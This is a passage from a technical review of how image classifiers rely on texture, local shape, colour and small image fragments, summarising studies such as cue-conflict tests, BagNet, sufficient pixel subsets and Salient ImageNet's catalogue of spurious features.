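- The texture in these images is not only texture. It also brings colours and pieces of shape from the original picture, such as parts of chairs or the faces of clocks.
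- Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. CNNs such as ResNet-50 average each feature over all positions, so the texture gets an advantage from its larger area.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

Two earlier results support the objection about area. In a control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, where the texture filled only the silhouette and the background stayed white, the CNNs had a weaker texture bias. On similar pictures, VGG-19 favoured texture by 23 to 17, a much weaker preference than the 83% VGG-16 showed on the cue-conflict images, though the two tests used different pictures and networks.

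Another weakness of the comparison with people is that they may sometimes choose the shape because they can't tell what the texture is. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images, and the participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures.

Instead of making the two compete, Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of information at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories, and altered them in four ways:

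- To disrupt global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, each about 75 pixels wide.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
- To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail such as fur but mostly preserves strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

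Twenty people saw one version of each photograph for a fifth of a second. They chose from a list of written names instead of icons, and could answer "not clear". For the models, Burgert and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the labels in a category and counted the answer as correct only if the total was above 50%. A picture could still count as a dog if the model split its probability among many breeds, so this splitting cannot explain the losses.

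The table gives the accuracy on altered photographs as a percentage of the accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 (CNN) | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
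| ConvNeXtV2 (CNN) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was weakened, but only 28% when shuffling broke up local shapes. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such CNNs depend mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. Training the same network for longer, with more varied image changes, more than doubled the 28%. Some newer CNNs still did poorly on the shuffled images, with MobileNetV3 keeping 22% of its accuracy and EfficientNet 24%.

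Removing colour did the least harm to every model in the table. Burgert and colleagues also weakened two kinds of information at once in ordinary photographs. ResNet-50 did best with only shape, worse with only texture, and lost almost all its accuracy with only colour. They also gave objects the wrong colours by swapping the red, green and blue values, with broadly similar results to greyscale. Colour was therefore rarely necessary for the right answer in these photographs. But these tests measured accuracy, so they don't show whether a model that mislabelled a wrongly coloured object tended to choose the label of something that colour.

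With only 16 categories, the test may understate how much texture matters. A classifier can tell a dog from a car without the texture of fur, but it may need that texture to tell one breed from another. When Burgert and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet labels, it kept an average of 62% of its accuracy after they weakened texture and 24% after they disrupted local shape. Local shape still mattered more than texture for 88% of the labels. But the Chesapeake Bay retriever was among the labels that depended unusually strongly on texture, and zebra, corn and spider's web depended unusually little on local shape.

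The order also changes with the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained new ResNet-50s on five collections of medical images and five of aerial or satellite images. Removing colour substantially lowered performance on most of the medical collections, where the colour of a skin mark or a stained tissue sample can be part of the diagnosis. It made no difference for chest X-rays, which are already grey. Weakening the texture substantially lowered performance on all five aerial and satellite collections, probably because repeated patterns define categories such as fields and residential areas. The same CNN design can therefore come to rely on quite different features, depending on what separates the labels in its training data.

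### Unequal amounts of damage

Comparing the 80% with the 28% is not straightforward because the two alterations removed unequal amounts of texture and shape. Burgert and colleagues measured texture by fine detail and local contrast, and shape by how well the edges matched those of the original. In a check on 800 ImageNet images with nearly the same filter settings, the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape. The 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape, a much larger reduction than the filter made in texture.

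A rough correction for how much texture or shape was removed still favours local shape. The filter removed 48% of the measured texture, and ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy, or 0.4 points for each point of texture. The shuffle removed 82% of the measured shape, and ResNet-50 lost 72% of its accuracy, or 0.9 points for each point of shape. This calculation assumes that accuracy falls linearly and that the two scales are comparable, and neither is likely to be quite true. Accuracy might fall much faster as the remaining texture is removed. Stronger filters would not resolve this, because they also blur the shapes. Ordinary Gaussian blur, for instance, left 35% of the texture but only 66% of the shape.

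Shuffling also adds sharp, straight edges where mismatched pieces meet. The texture measure cannot detect these added edges because Burgert and colleagues capped it at 100%. As a separate control, they copied the narrow strips along the block edges from a shuffled photograph onto the original and left everything else in place. The table shows the accuracy that remained.

| Model | Grid | Edges only | Full shuffle |
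|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 4 by 4 | 81% | 55% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 8 by 8 | 54% | 7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 4 by 4 | 96% | 86% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 8 by 8 | 91% | 35% |

The full shuffle always did more harm, so the added edges can't account for the whole effect. But with the 8 by 8 grid, the edges alone removed nearly half of the basic ResNet-50's accuracy, much as black squares did in the masking experiments, so part of its 72% loss on the 6 by 6 grid is probably a reaction to the grid. The control doesn't completely isolate the effect of the edges, because they also interrupt some contours. The edges hardly affected ConvNeXtV2, so its loss under the full shuffle is better evidence that the model needs intact local shapes.

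Training may explain why some models are less affected by the edges. The CutMix training method pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, which produces the same kind of straight, sudden border. According to the settings that Burgert and colleagues compiled, the four CNNs trained with CutMix kept between 44% and 65% of their accuracy under the 6 by 6 shuffle, compared with between 22% and 42% for the four trained without it. The eight models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't prove that CutMix made the difference, but Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that similar training methods may have affected the results.

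Another limitation is that most of the 800 photographs were the ones a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Such photographs probably show their objects clearly and contain several kinds of evidence for the right label, so losing one kind may reduce accuracy less than it would for an average photograph. This could partly explain why ResNet-50 lost less accuracy here than on the full set of 1,000 labels. It is less clear whether the selection favoured shape over texture.

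The finding about global shape is more secure because two different experiments support it. Baker and colleagues' networks gave the same labels after the overall shape was disrupted, and the basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when large pieces of a photograph changed places.

### Separate pictures for shape and texture

Kim and colleagues argue that cue-conflict images can't fairly measure preference, because style transfer doesn't control how much shape and texture each image contains. A keyboard with elephant skin, for example, may no longer look like a keyboard. They made a benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, in which shape and texture appear in separate pictures. It has ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberry and cheetah. The shape pictures are white contours on black, and the texture pictures consist of rearranged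 patches from inside the object. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

Each picture has one correct label, and the score depends on how highly a classifier ranks it among all its labels:

sensitivity = (1/r_1 + 1/r_2 + … + 1/r_N) / N

Here N is the number of pictures, and r_1 to r_N are the ranks of the correct labels. A correct label contributes 1 if it is ranked first, 0.5 if second, and 0.01 if hundredth. Kim and colleagues calculate the score separately for shape and texture, so a classifier can score well or badly on both.

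A standard ResNet-50 scored almost equally for shape (0.563) and texture (0.568), but its shape bias on the cue-conflict images was only 22%. CNNs as a group still did better with texture, giving the right top label for 63% of the texture pictures and 46% of the shape pictures.

The separate scores also show that the shape-bias formula can give a high value to a model that is not good at recognising shapes. One ResNet-50 had adversarial training, which exposes a model to small pixel changes designed to cause errors, with a high limit on the size of those changes. Its shape bias on cue-conflict images rose to 74%, but its sensitivity to both shape and texture was lower than the standard model's, at 0.429 for shape and 0.503 for texture.

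Kim and colleagues also applied Burgert and colleagues' suppression test to ResNet-50s trained by different methods. They expected models trained to focus on shape to show a stronger preference for it, and report that REFINED-BIAS showed this but the suppression test did not. This is a weak argument against the suppression test, because the training may have failed to increase the models' use of shape.

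The choice of categories also matters. When Kim and colleagues repeated their analysis with categories that have neither a distinctive shape nor a distinctive texture, none of the expected shifts towards shape was statistically significant. Dog breeds may well be such a case, since many have similar bodies and coats. A picture that contains only shape tests whether a model can use shape at all, but a model that can may still depend on texture when an ordinary photograph offers both. Baker and colleagues call this possibility the latency problem.

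### Models that learn from images and text

Of all the models Burgert and colleagues tested, CLIP came closest to people overall. It kept 75.8% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted, compared with 76.3% for people. When texture was weakened, it kept 94.9%. The researchers suggest that learning from descriptions makes a model rely more on what a picture shows and less on its surface detail.

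The evidence that training on text explains CLIP's result is weak. DeiT, which learned from ImageNet labels alone, kept 73.0% when local shape was disrupted, only about 3 points less than CLIP. CLIP was also trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, so the amount of data could explain the difference equally well.

Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, training only a new final layer for each to choose among the ImageNet labels. All three showed a preference for shape on REFINED-BIAS, while results on the cue-conflict images were inconsistent. Kim and colleagues found the same preference in three versions of DINOv2, which learns from images without any text, so text is not necessary for a preference for shape.

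These results may not apply to multimodal language models, where the language part of the system may also affect the answer.

### Predictions for a distorted dog's face

The two main explanations make different predictions about the hypothetical dog, provided that the distortion changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the dog | If texture matters most | If local shape matters most |
|---|---|---|
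| Eyes, ears and nose change places as intact pieces | Usually still a dog | Usually still a dog |
| Eyes, ears and nose are warped or broken up, fur intact | Usually still a dog | Often another label |
| Fur is smoothed, contours intact | Often another label | Usually still a dog |
| Fur is replaced by another surface, contours intact | Often the label of the new surface | Usually still a dog |

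For the basic ResNet-50, the suppression test supports the local-shape explanation in the second and third rows, subject to the reservations about the grid and the filter. The cue-conflict experiment supports the texture explanation in the last row. These results may be compatible, because smoothing the dog's fur lowers the dog logit but gives little support to any other label, whereas replacing the fur with elephant skin also raises the elephant logit. A classifier could therefore be fairly accurate without texture and still mislabel an object that has the texture of another.

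If the distortion only breaks up the eyes and muzzle, the local-shape explanation predicts that the classifier will often fail to recognise the dog, but it doesn't predict which wrong label, such as "goldfish", the classifier will give instead. Burgert and colleagues report how often the models were right, but not which wrong labels they gave.

Colour could also contribute. Converting intact photographs to greyscale barely reduces accuracy, but an orange coat may determine the label once the evidence of a dog is gone. An experimenter could check this by converting the distorted picture to greyscale and running the classifier again. If "goldfish" lost most of its probability, the orange coat had probably helped to produce that label.

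## How little of a picture is enough: small patches, speckles and pasted objects

In a test of sufficiency, an experimenter keeps only a small fragment of a photograph and checks whether the classifier still gives the same label. For example, if a few patches of speckled cloth are enough for "strawberry", that may help explain why the classifier gives that label to a damaged picture of a dog.

### A classifier that scores each patch separately

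Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a classifier that can use only small fragments. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which they replaced most of the 3 by 3 filters with filters that cover a single position. As a result, each final feature depends on only a small square of the photograph, which is 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide in different versions. BagNet then labels a photograph in four steps:

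1. It computes 2,048 features for each patch.
2. It turns the features of each patch into a score for every label, using the same weights for all patches.
3. It averages each label's scores over all the patches, which gives the logit.
4. It applies softmax to the logits.

The average doesn't depend on where each patch was. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five unconnected wheels would therefore give more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

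Top-5 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the correct label is among the five most probable. With 17-pixel patches, each covering about 0.6% of a photograph, BagNet reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, which cover about 2.2%, it reached 87.6%. Inception v3, a CNN that isn't restricted to small patches, reaches 93.6%. Top-5 accuracy is a lenient measure, especially for dogs, because a classifier can rank four wrong breeds above the right one and still count as correct.

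BagNet adds up its patch scores, so Brendel and Bethge could trace a wrong label to the patches that caused it. BagNet labelled a photograph of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because the edges of some green cucumber pieces looked like apple. It labelled a photograph of a miniskirt "book jacket" because of lettering in the picture. Fingers in front of a greenish background were strong evidence for the tench, a large fish, because anglers often hold up their catch for the camera. VGG-16 also misclassified the cleaver and the miniskirt, but not necessarily because of the same patches.

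### A dog in a red scarf

Suppose a photo shows a dog in a red speckled scarf, and a simplified BagNet with a single label for all dogs divides it into 100 patches that don't overlap. In this invented example, twenty patches from the face score +10 each for "dog", fifteen from the scarf score +6 each for "strawberry", and all other scores are zero.

dog = (20 × 10) / 100 = 2.0

strawberry = (15 × 6) / 100 = 0.9

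The classifier correctly answers "dog". Now suppose a distortion of the face reduces the scores of fifteen face patches to zero:

dog = (5 × 10) / 100 = 0.5

strawberry = (15 × 6) / 100 = 0.9

The answer is now "strawberry", although the scarf gives no more evidence for that label than it did before. The change is also sudden. With ten face patches destroyed, "dog" would still score 1.0 against 0.9 for "strawberry", but with twelve destroyed it would score only 0.8. If the distortion moved the face patches without damaging them, "dog" would keep its score of 2.0.

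The example explains why the classifier chooses "strawberry" but not why it would be highly confident in that label. If the other 998 labels have logits of zero, "strawberry" has the highest probability, but that probability is only about 0.25%. If every patch score were ten times as large, the same damage would give "strawberry" a probability of about 88%.

### How closely ordinary networks resemble a BagNet

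ResNet-50 also averages its features over the picture, so we could split its logits into a score for each position in the same way. But each score can depend on a large part of the photograph, so damage to the dog's face could also change the scores at the scarf.

Brendel and Bethge tested for such interactions by covering squares of a photograph with the average colour, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the separate effects of covering squares that are far enough apart add up exactly to the effect of covering them all. This was nearly true of VGG-16 when the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions.

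They also scrambled photographs, keeping the local patterns but not the overall arrangement, and VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The scrambling method doesn't work for ResNets, so they have no comparable result. The scarf example is therefore a fairly good approximation for VGG-16 and a rougher one for ResNet-50.

BagNet's accuracy shows that small patches contain enough information to label most ImageNet photographs. But BagNet can't use anything larger, so its accuracy doesn't show how much other networks depend on small patches.

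### Red, speckles and outline

No published test with a red speckled scarf was found, so the strawberry label in the example is a hypothesis. There is some evidence about real strawberries. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017), Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues examined the four features most relevant to "strawberry" in a middle layer of GoogLeNet. The most relevant responded to red objects, the next two to dots and bumps, and the fourth to natural objects with a triangular shape. The researchers conclude that GoogLeNet detects strawberries by colour, texture and shape, in that order of importance.

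A red scarf with pale dots could plausibly activate the first three of these features. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compares ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer and also describes a visual concept for "strawberry" made up of close-ups of the fruit's texture and seeds.

Removing colour alone can make a classifier give a picture an unrelated label. Alsallakh and colleagues found that GoogLeNet often misclassified unripe strawberries and greyscale pictures of strawberries, which did not activate the network's feature for red. When they converted the whole validation set to greyscale, performance on fruits as a group dropped by 60%. GoogLeNet mostly confused greyscale pictures of food with things from other groups, including tableware, containers, fungi and fishes.

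This seems to conflict with Burgert and colleagues' finding that greyscale barely reduced accuracy, but they tested 16 everyday categories, and an average across categories can hide a large effect on fruit. The effect of greyscale also depends on the network and the labels. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) reports that greyscale raised the top-1 error of VGG-M, an older CNN, from 27.5% to 51.1% on a subset of ImageNet.

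A classifier can rely on colour as much for some dog breeds as for fruit. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports a test of a classifier on photographs it had labelled correctly, with two of the three colour channels swapped. The classifier kept the right label for 1.4% of the oranges, 1.2% of the Rottweilers, and none of the redbones or Rhodesian ridgebacks. Each label had only 31 to 42 photographs, and the classifier may have labelled some of the dogs as other breeds.

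An experimenter could separate the three kinds of evidence for "strawberry" by changing one at a time:

| Change to the picture | If the label depends on red | If it depends on speckles | If it depends on the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert it to greyscale | Label changes | Label stays | Label stays |
| Shuffle pieces larger than a seed but smaller than the berry | Label stays | Label stays | Label changes |
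| Smooth away the fine detail | Label stays | Label changes | Label stays |

These predictions hold only if each change affects only the feature it targets. Greyscale can also reduce the contrast between the seeds and the flesh, a filter that preserves strong edges may preserve the seeds too, and shuffling adds straight edges. If the label stays the same after all three changes, the classifier may have several kinds of evidence, each enough on its own, and the experimenter would have to remove two at once.

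The speckles are an insufficient feature of strawberries rather than a spurious one, so cropping the background out of every strawberry photograph in the training data would not remove them.

### A leopard-print sofa

A well-known case also involves one object with another's pattern. Khurshudov (2015), in *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*, gave a picture of a leopard-print sofa to CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. CaffeNet returned label 290, which is "jaguar" in the usual ImageNet list. He also tried several commercial services, and acknowledged turning the sofa on its side for one of them.

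Khurshudov guesses that this happens because spots help tell leopards, jaguars and cheetahs apart and are visible in almost any pose, while sofas with such a pattern are rare in the training data. A CNN can therefore do well by matching spots all over the picture, without analysing the animal's body.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single picture without a control. Testing the same sofa in plain fabric would have shown whether the pattern caused the label. Even that would not settle the dispute about texture and local shape, because a jaguar's spots form rings with a smaller spot inside, and a classifier could treat each ring as a small shape.

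### Labels from a twentieth of the pixels

BagNet's patches are small but still contain recognisable parts of objects. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for even smaller fragments, made up of individual pixels from anywhere in the picture. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels S that keeps the classifier's probability for its original label c at or above a chosen threshold t:

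P(c, with only the pixels in S visible) ≥ t

They replaced all the other pixels with the average value over the dataset. The search works backwards from the complete picture:

1. It masks each remaining pixel in turn to measure how much the label's probability falls.
2. It permanently masks the pixel whose loss does the least harm, and returns to the first step.
3. From the pixels that lasted longest, it keeps just enough to reach the threshold.

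Most of their tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels on a side, with ten labels. With a threshold of 99%, the average subset contained less than 5% of the picture's pixels. They then kept 5% of the pixels in every test picture, about 51 pixels, and measured the accuracy of CNNs trained on complete pictures.

| Model | Complete pictures | Selected 5% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
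| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

The models were on average slightly more confident about the selected pixels than about the complete pictures. Four people who tried to label the same kind of fragments got only 19.2% right, where guessing would give 10%. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier labels a picture with high confidence based on parts that mean nothing to people.

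However, the search uses the classifier's own output to choose among an enormous number of possible subsets, so it may find pixels that work only for that classifier. One ResNet18 classified 94.8% of the subsets selected for it correctly, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, got only 25.8% of those subsets right.

Carter and colleagues argue that the fragments still contain real statistical patterns. New models trained on the selected 5% of each training picture were about 92% to 95% accurate on the selected 5% of each test picture, while models trained and tested on random pixels were only 50% to 54% accurate.

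The weakness in this argument is that the choice of pixels could itself reveal the original classifier's answer, because that classifier had processed each complete test picture before the search chose which pixels to keep. If the search tended to keep pixels in one arrangement for ships and another for frogs, a new model could learn to tell them apart by the arrangement. Random pixels don't have this problem, so the 50% result for them is better evidence of how much information a few pixels contain.

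Masking one pixel at a time would take too long on ImageNet, so Carter and colleagues masked many pixels per step, using the network's gradient to estimate the effect of every pixel at once. On average, 9.1% of a photograph was enough for Inception v3 to give its original label at least 90% confidence. For a pizza, the sufficient pixels were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. A new Inception v3 trained and tested on a selected 10% of each picture's pixels labelled 71.4% of the validation pictures correctly, compared with 77.5% for the standard model on complete pictures.

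The sufficient pixels were concentrated along the borders of the photographs, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign that the model relies heavily on backgrounds. But the search method may be partly responsible. On CIFAR-10, their faster method also found subsets with many pixels near the edges, and they explain that the two methods find different but equally valid subsets. The concentration at the borders therefore doesn't show that Inception v3 relies more on those pixels than on the object.

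Combining several networks made the subsets larger. Carter and colleagues averaged the logits of five networks that differed only in their random starting points, and also tried an ensemble of 15 networks with three designs. Accuracy also rose, from 95.2% to 96.1% for ResNet18. They suggest that different networks rely on different subsets, so an ensemble becomes confident only when several kinds of evidence are present. They regard larger subsets as an improvement because people labelled subsets more accurately when more pixels were visible. This evidence is indirect, because a larger subset could still consist of meaningless pixels.

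### Minimal pixel sets in 15 models

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compares which pixels are enough for newer and larger models to give a photograph its original label. It uses a program called ReX, which covers different regions of the photograph, checks which combinations keep the label, and divides the useful regions into smaller ones. ReX then ranks the pixels and adds them to a blank picture until the label returns. The resulting set of pixels is only approximately minimal, because finding the exact minimum would take too much computation.

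They tested three models from each of five families on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the average share of the picture each model needed, calculated only from the half of the photographs that have published labels.

| Family | Share of the picture needed |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 (CNN) | 5.0% to 8.1% |
| EVA (transformer) | 5.4% to 7.0% |
| ViT (transformer) | 9.9% to 15.6% |
| ResNet-152 (CNN) | 13.4% to 14.4% |
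| Inception (CNN) | 23.0% to 25.0% |

Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting, but these models may instead be better at handling blank areas. ConvNeXt-V2 and EVA both learned from pictures with hidden parts before they learned the ImageNet labels, so a mostly blank picture is closer to their training data. Kelly and colleagues also note that Inception may need more pixels because it handles masked pictures poorly. The size of a set therefore partly measures missingness bias, the effect that the blank areas themselves have on a model's output.

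How much of the picture a classifier needs also depends on the search method. Inception v3 needed 23.9% in this study but 9.1% in Carter and colleagues' study, even though that study used a stricter standard, a probability of at least 90%. ReX requires only that the original label rank first, which can happen at a very low probability.

The pixel sets also differed in location. Kelly and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets as twice the number of shared pixels divided by the total size of both sets, which gives 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no pixels in common. The average overlap between the best models of different families was between 0.14 and 0.30. Part of this difference is unavoidable when the sets are unequal in size. EVA's best model needed about 5% of the picture and Inception's best about 23%. Their overlap was 0.14, and it would have been only about 0.38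 even if the smaller set had always lain entirely inside the larger one.

Wrong answers had larger sets than correct ones by an average of 2.6% of the picture. Carter and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10. The studies used different data, models, search methods and standards for what counts as sufficient, so the size of a set isn't yet a dependable sign that an answer is wrong.

In one of the errors, all the best models labelled a grey fox "hyena". Their sets lay around the middle and rear of its body. None included the tail, whose black stripe and tip help people to recognise the species. The tail may have had no effect on the models' output, or it may have supported "grey fox" and been left out because the search selected for support for "hyena".

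### Why a sufficient fragment may not be what the model uses

The dog in the red scarf shows how a fragment can be enough to produce a label that the classifier doesn't give the whole picture. With everything but the scarf blanked out, the invented BagNet would output "strawberry" by 0.9 to 0. It labels the intact picture "dog" because the face provides stronger evidence, which a fragment test removes.

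*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) looks for minimal groups of regions that keep at least 90% of the original score when the rest of the picture is blurred, and notes that one picture often has several such groups. In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, any one berry might be enough. The classifier may still combine evidence from all of them, which a search that stops at the first sufficient berry can't show.

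Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, make a related distinction between pixels that are enough to produce a label and pixels that strongly affect the output when changed slightly. A pixel may have this effect even though the same information appears elsewhere in the picture. To find sufficient regions, they fill the rest of the picture with blurred and distorted versions of the same photograph, which avoids large blank areas. They still found that different classifier designs often rely on different regions. But the blur preserves the rough layout and colours, so a region that is sufficient with this filling may not be sufficient alone.

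A stronger test also removes the fragment from the full picture. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes an explanation as complete if it is both sufficient and necessary for the label and contains no unneeded pixels. No single berry in the basket would qualify, because removing it would leave the others.

### Pasting a traffic light onto a bee

Experimenters can also add a suspected feature to a complete photograph and leave most of the original picture visible. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) did this with ResNet-50. They first used an image generator to produce patches that made the network label photographs of bees "fly". The generator produced recognisable patterns, including coloured circles, whereas an optimiser choosing every pixel freely would often have produced meaningless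 noise. The researchers guessed that coloured circles on a picture of a bee push the network towards "fly", and looked for a natural object with that pattern.

In one photograph, the network gave "bee" a probability of 55%. After the researchers pasted in a traffic light, the network gave "fly" a probability of 97%. A traffic light is not part of a fly, and people would not expect to see the two together.

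A sum of patch scores could explain this result. Bees and flies look alike, so "fly" probably had a fairly high logit in the original photograph, and a modest contribution from the circles might have been enough to make it the top label. The same traffic light pasted onto a photograph of a sofa might not produce "fly". The network could also treat the circles differently when a bee is present, which would require the kind of interaction that BagNet lacks.

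The published examples are not typical, because for each kind of paste Casper and colleagues show the six photographs out of 50 in which the probability of the intended wrong label rose most. For most kinds, they tried up to ten natural objects. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept. In a separate baseline test, they pasted in small pictures of the target object itself, and its label received an average probability of only 0.24%, so most pasted objects probably have little effect on the label.

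The pasted traffic light also covers part of the photograph and adds sharp edges. An experimenter could separate these effects from the effect of the coloured circles by pasting a greyscale copy of the traffic light in the same place, and then a plain rectangle of the same size. If only the coloured version produced "fly", colour would be a necessary part of the cause.

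## Searching ImageNet for spurious features

People found the earlier examples by thinking of them, as with the traffic light on the bee, or by coming across them, as with the angler's fingers around the tench. Nobody can search all 1.28 million training photographs for such cases, and people who guess what to look for may miss cues that only a classifier uses. Several research groups have therefore used a classifier's features to sort the photographs, so people need to judge only a few pictures per feature.

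### Five features for each label

Singla and Feizi built their catalogue, Salient ImageNet, from a ResNet-50 with adversarial training. The features of such a model are easier to interpret. When a program alters a picture to increase one of them, people can usually see what has changed, whereas with an ordinary model the changes often look like noise. The network has 2,048 features, too many to inspect for every label, so they calculated how much each one contributes to a label's logit on average:

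importance of feature j for label k = (average of f_j over the training photographs that the network labels k) × w_kj

The researchers kept the five most important features for each label. Earlier researchers had chosen features linked to a network's mistakes, but that method can miss a label that the network gets right for the wrong reason. If every photograph of a duck shows water, a network that detects only water makes no mistakes on ducks.

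Online workers then saw the five photographs that activated the feature most, heat maps of where it was active, and copies of the photographs altered to activate it more strongly. The altered copies helped when a heat map covered two things. One heat map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the feature responded to the wires. Five workers judged each feature, and it counted as spurious if most of them said it was on a separate object or in the background.

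The first catalogue covered 232 labels, chosen mainly because models did very well or very badly on them. Workers judged 160 of its 1,160 features (five per label) spurious, and 93 labels had at least one spurious feature. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five were spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the catalogue to all 1,000 labels. Of the 5,000 label-feature pairs, 630 were spurious, spread over 357 labels. For 15 labels, all of the top five features were spurious.

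To cover more photographs without more judging, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training photographs of a label that most activated each feature, and assumed that the heat maps marked the same thing in all of them. Workers checked this by comparing the five photographs with the strongest activation to the five with the weakest, and confirmed it for 152 of the 160 spurious features. In the extended catalogue, they confirmed it for 96.5% of the core features and 86.8% of the spurious ones. The heat maps for the 83 spurious features they didn't confirm may mark different things in different photographs.

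### Noise in the water around a drake

The heat maps also serve as masks, with values from 0 to 1, for adding random noise to one region of a photograph:

noisy pixel = original pixel + σ × random number × mask

With σ at 0.25, the picture's content is still easy to recognise. A standard ResNet-50 correctly labelled 95.4% of the training photographs of drakes (male ducks). Noise over either of the two spurious regions, one of which was the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise over parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. For 34 of the 93 labels, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region did.

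But a spurious region is often larger than a core one, so it receives more noise in total. Singla and Feizi also compared the regions for 15 labels with about equal total noise, and reported similar trends. The spurious region still mattered more for 11 labels, including the drake, for which noise there now caused losses of 42 points or more, against at most 17 for the core region. For the house finch, however, stronger noise on the bird raised the loss from 3 points to 60, compared with 25 for the spurious region. The core region also came to matter more for the coucal, the jacamar and, narrowly, the bulbul. Equal totals aren't entirely fair either, because the same amount of noise does more damage when it is concentrated in a small area.

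Averaged over the labels, noise on core regions reduced accuracy about as much as noise on spurious regions in all four standard CNNs they tested. They conclude that the models do not distinguish between the two kinds of region. This is weaker evidence than the result for the drake, because the averages for core and spurious features come from different photographs.

### Neural principal components

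Individual features are not always the best units to search. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that a network with 2,048 features and 1,000 labels has to reuse features, and that several of a label's top five features may respond to the same thing. For "badger", three of the five had the same five top photographs. A cue that appears in only some of a label's photographs can also affect the average too little to reach the top five.

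They applied principal component analysis to the training photographs of one label at a time. This method finds the directions in which a set of measurements varies most. For each photograph of a hummingbird, they listed the 2,048 contributions to the hummingbird logit (each feature multiplied by its weight) and subtracted the average list. Contributions that tend to rise and fall together form a component. One component corresponded to bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of the hummingbird photographs and partly visible in another 15%.

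In the formula, c is a photograph's list of contributions, m is the average list for the label, and v_l is component l, a list of 2,048 numbers whose squares add up to 1. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results:

α_l = (sum of the entries of v_l) × (v_l · (c − m))

logit_k = α_1 + α_2 + … + α_2048 + constant

The constant is the logit for the average list, so α_l is the number of points that component l adds to or subtracts from that logit. Suppose a network had only two features, with average contributions of 4 and 2, and a photograph with a feeder had contributions of 7 and 6, which exceed the averages by 3 and 4. If the feeder component is (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The component's entries add up to 1.4, so α is 1.4 × 5 = 7, and the feeder component adds 7 points to the hummingbird logit.

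Neuhaus and colleagues also used an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each of a label's 128 most variable components, a program changed a plain grey image, within a limit, to make α as large as possible. They kept the ten components whose images got the highest probability for the label. Starting from grey matters because a program that starts with a photograph of a hummingbird will usually leave the hummingbird in the picture. If an image made from grey shows a feeder and no bird, and the classifier gives "hummingbird" a high probability, the feeder alone is probably enough to produce that label.

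A machine-learning researcher then marked a component as spurious if the generated image, the top five training photographs and the heat maps all pointed to something other than the labelled object. This took about 45 seconds per label, or 13 hours in all, and produced 337 components. A second person checked these and removed the disputed ones, which left 322 components for 233 labels. The second person didn't check unmarked components, so this step couldn't catch any spurious ones the researcher had missed.

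### Feeders without hummingbirds

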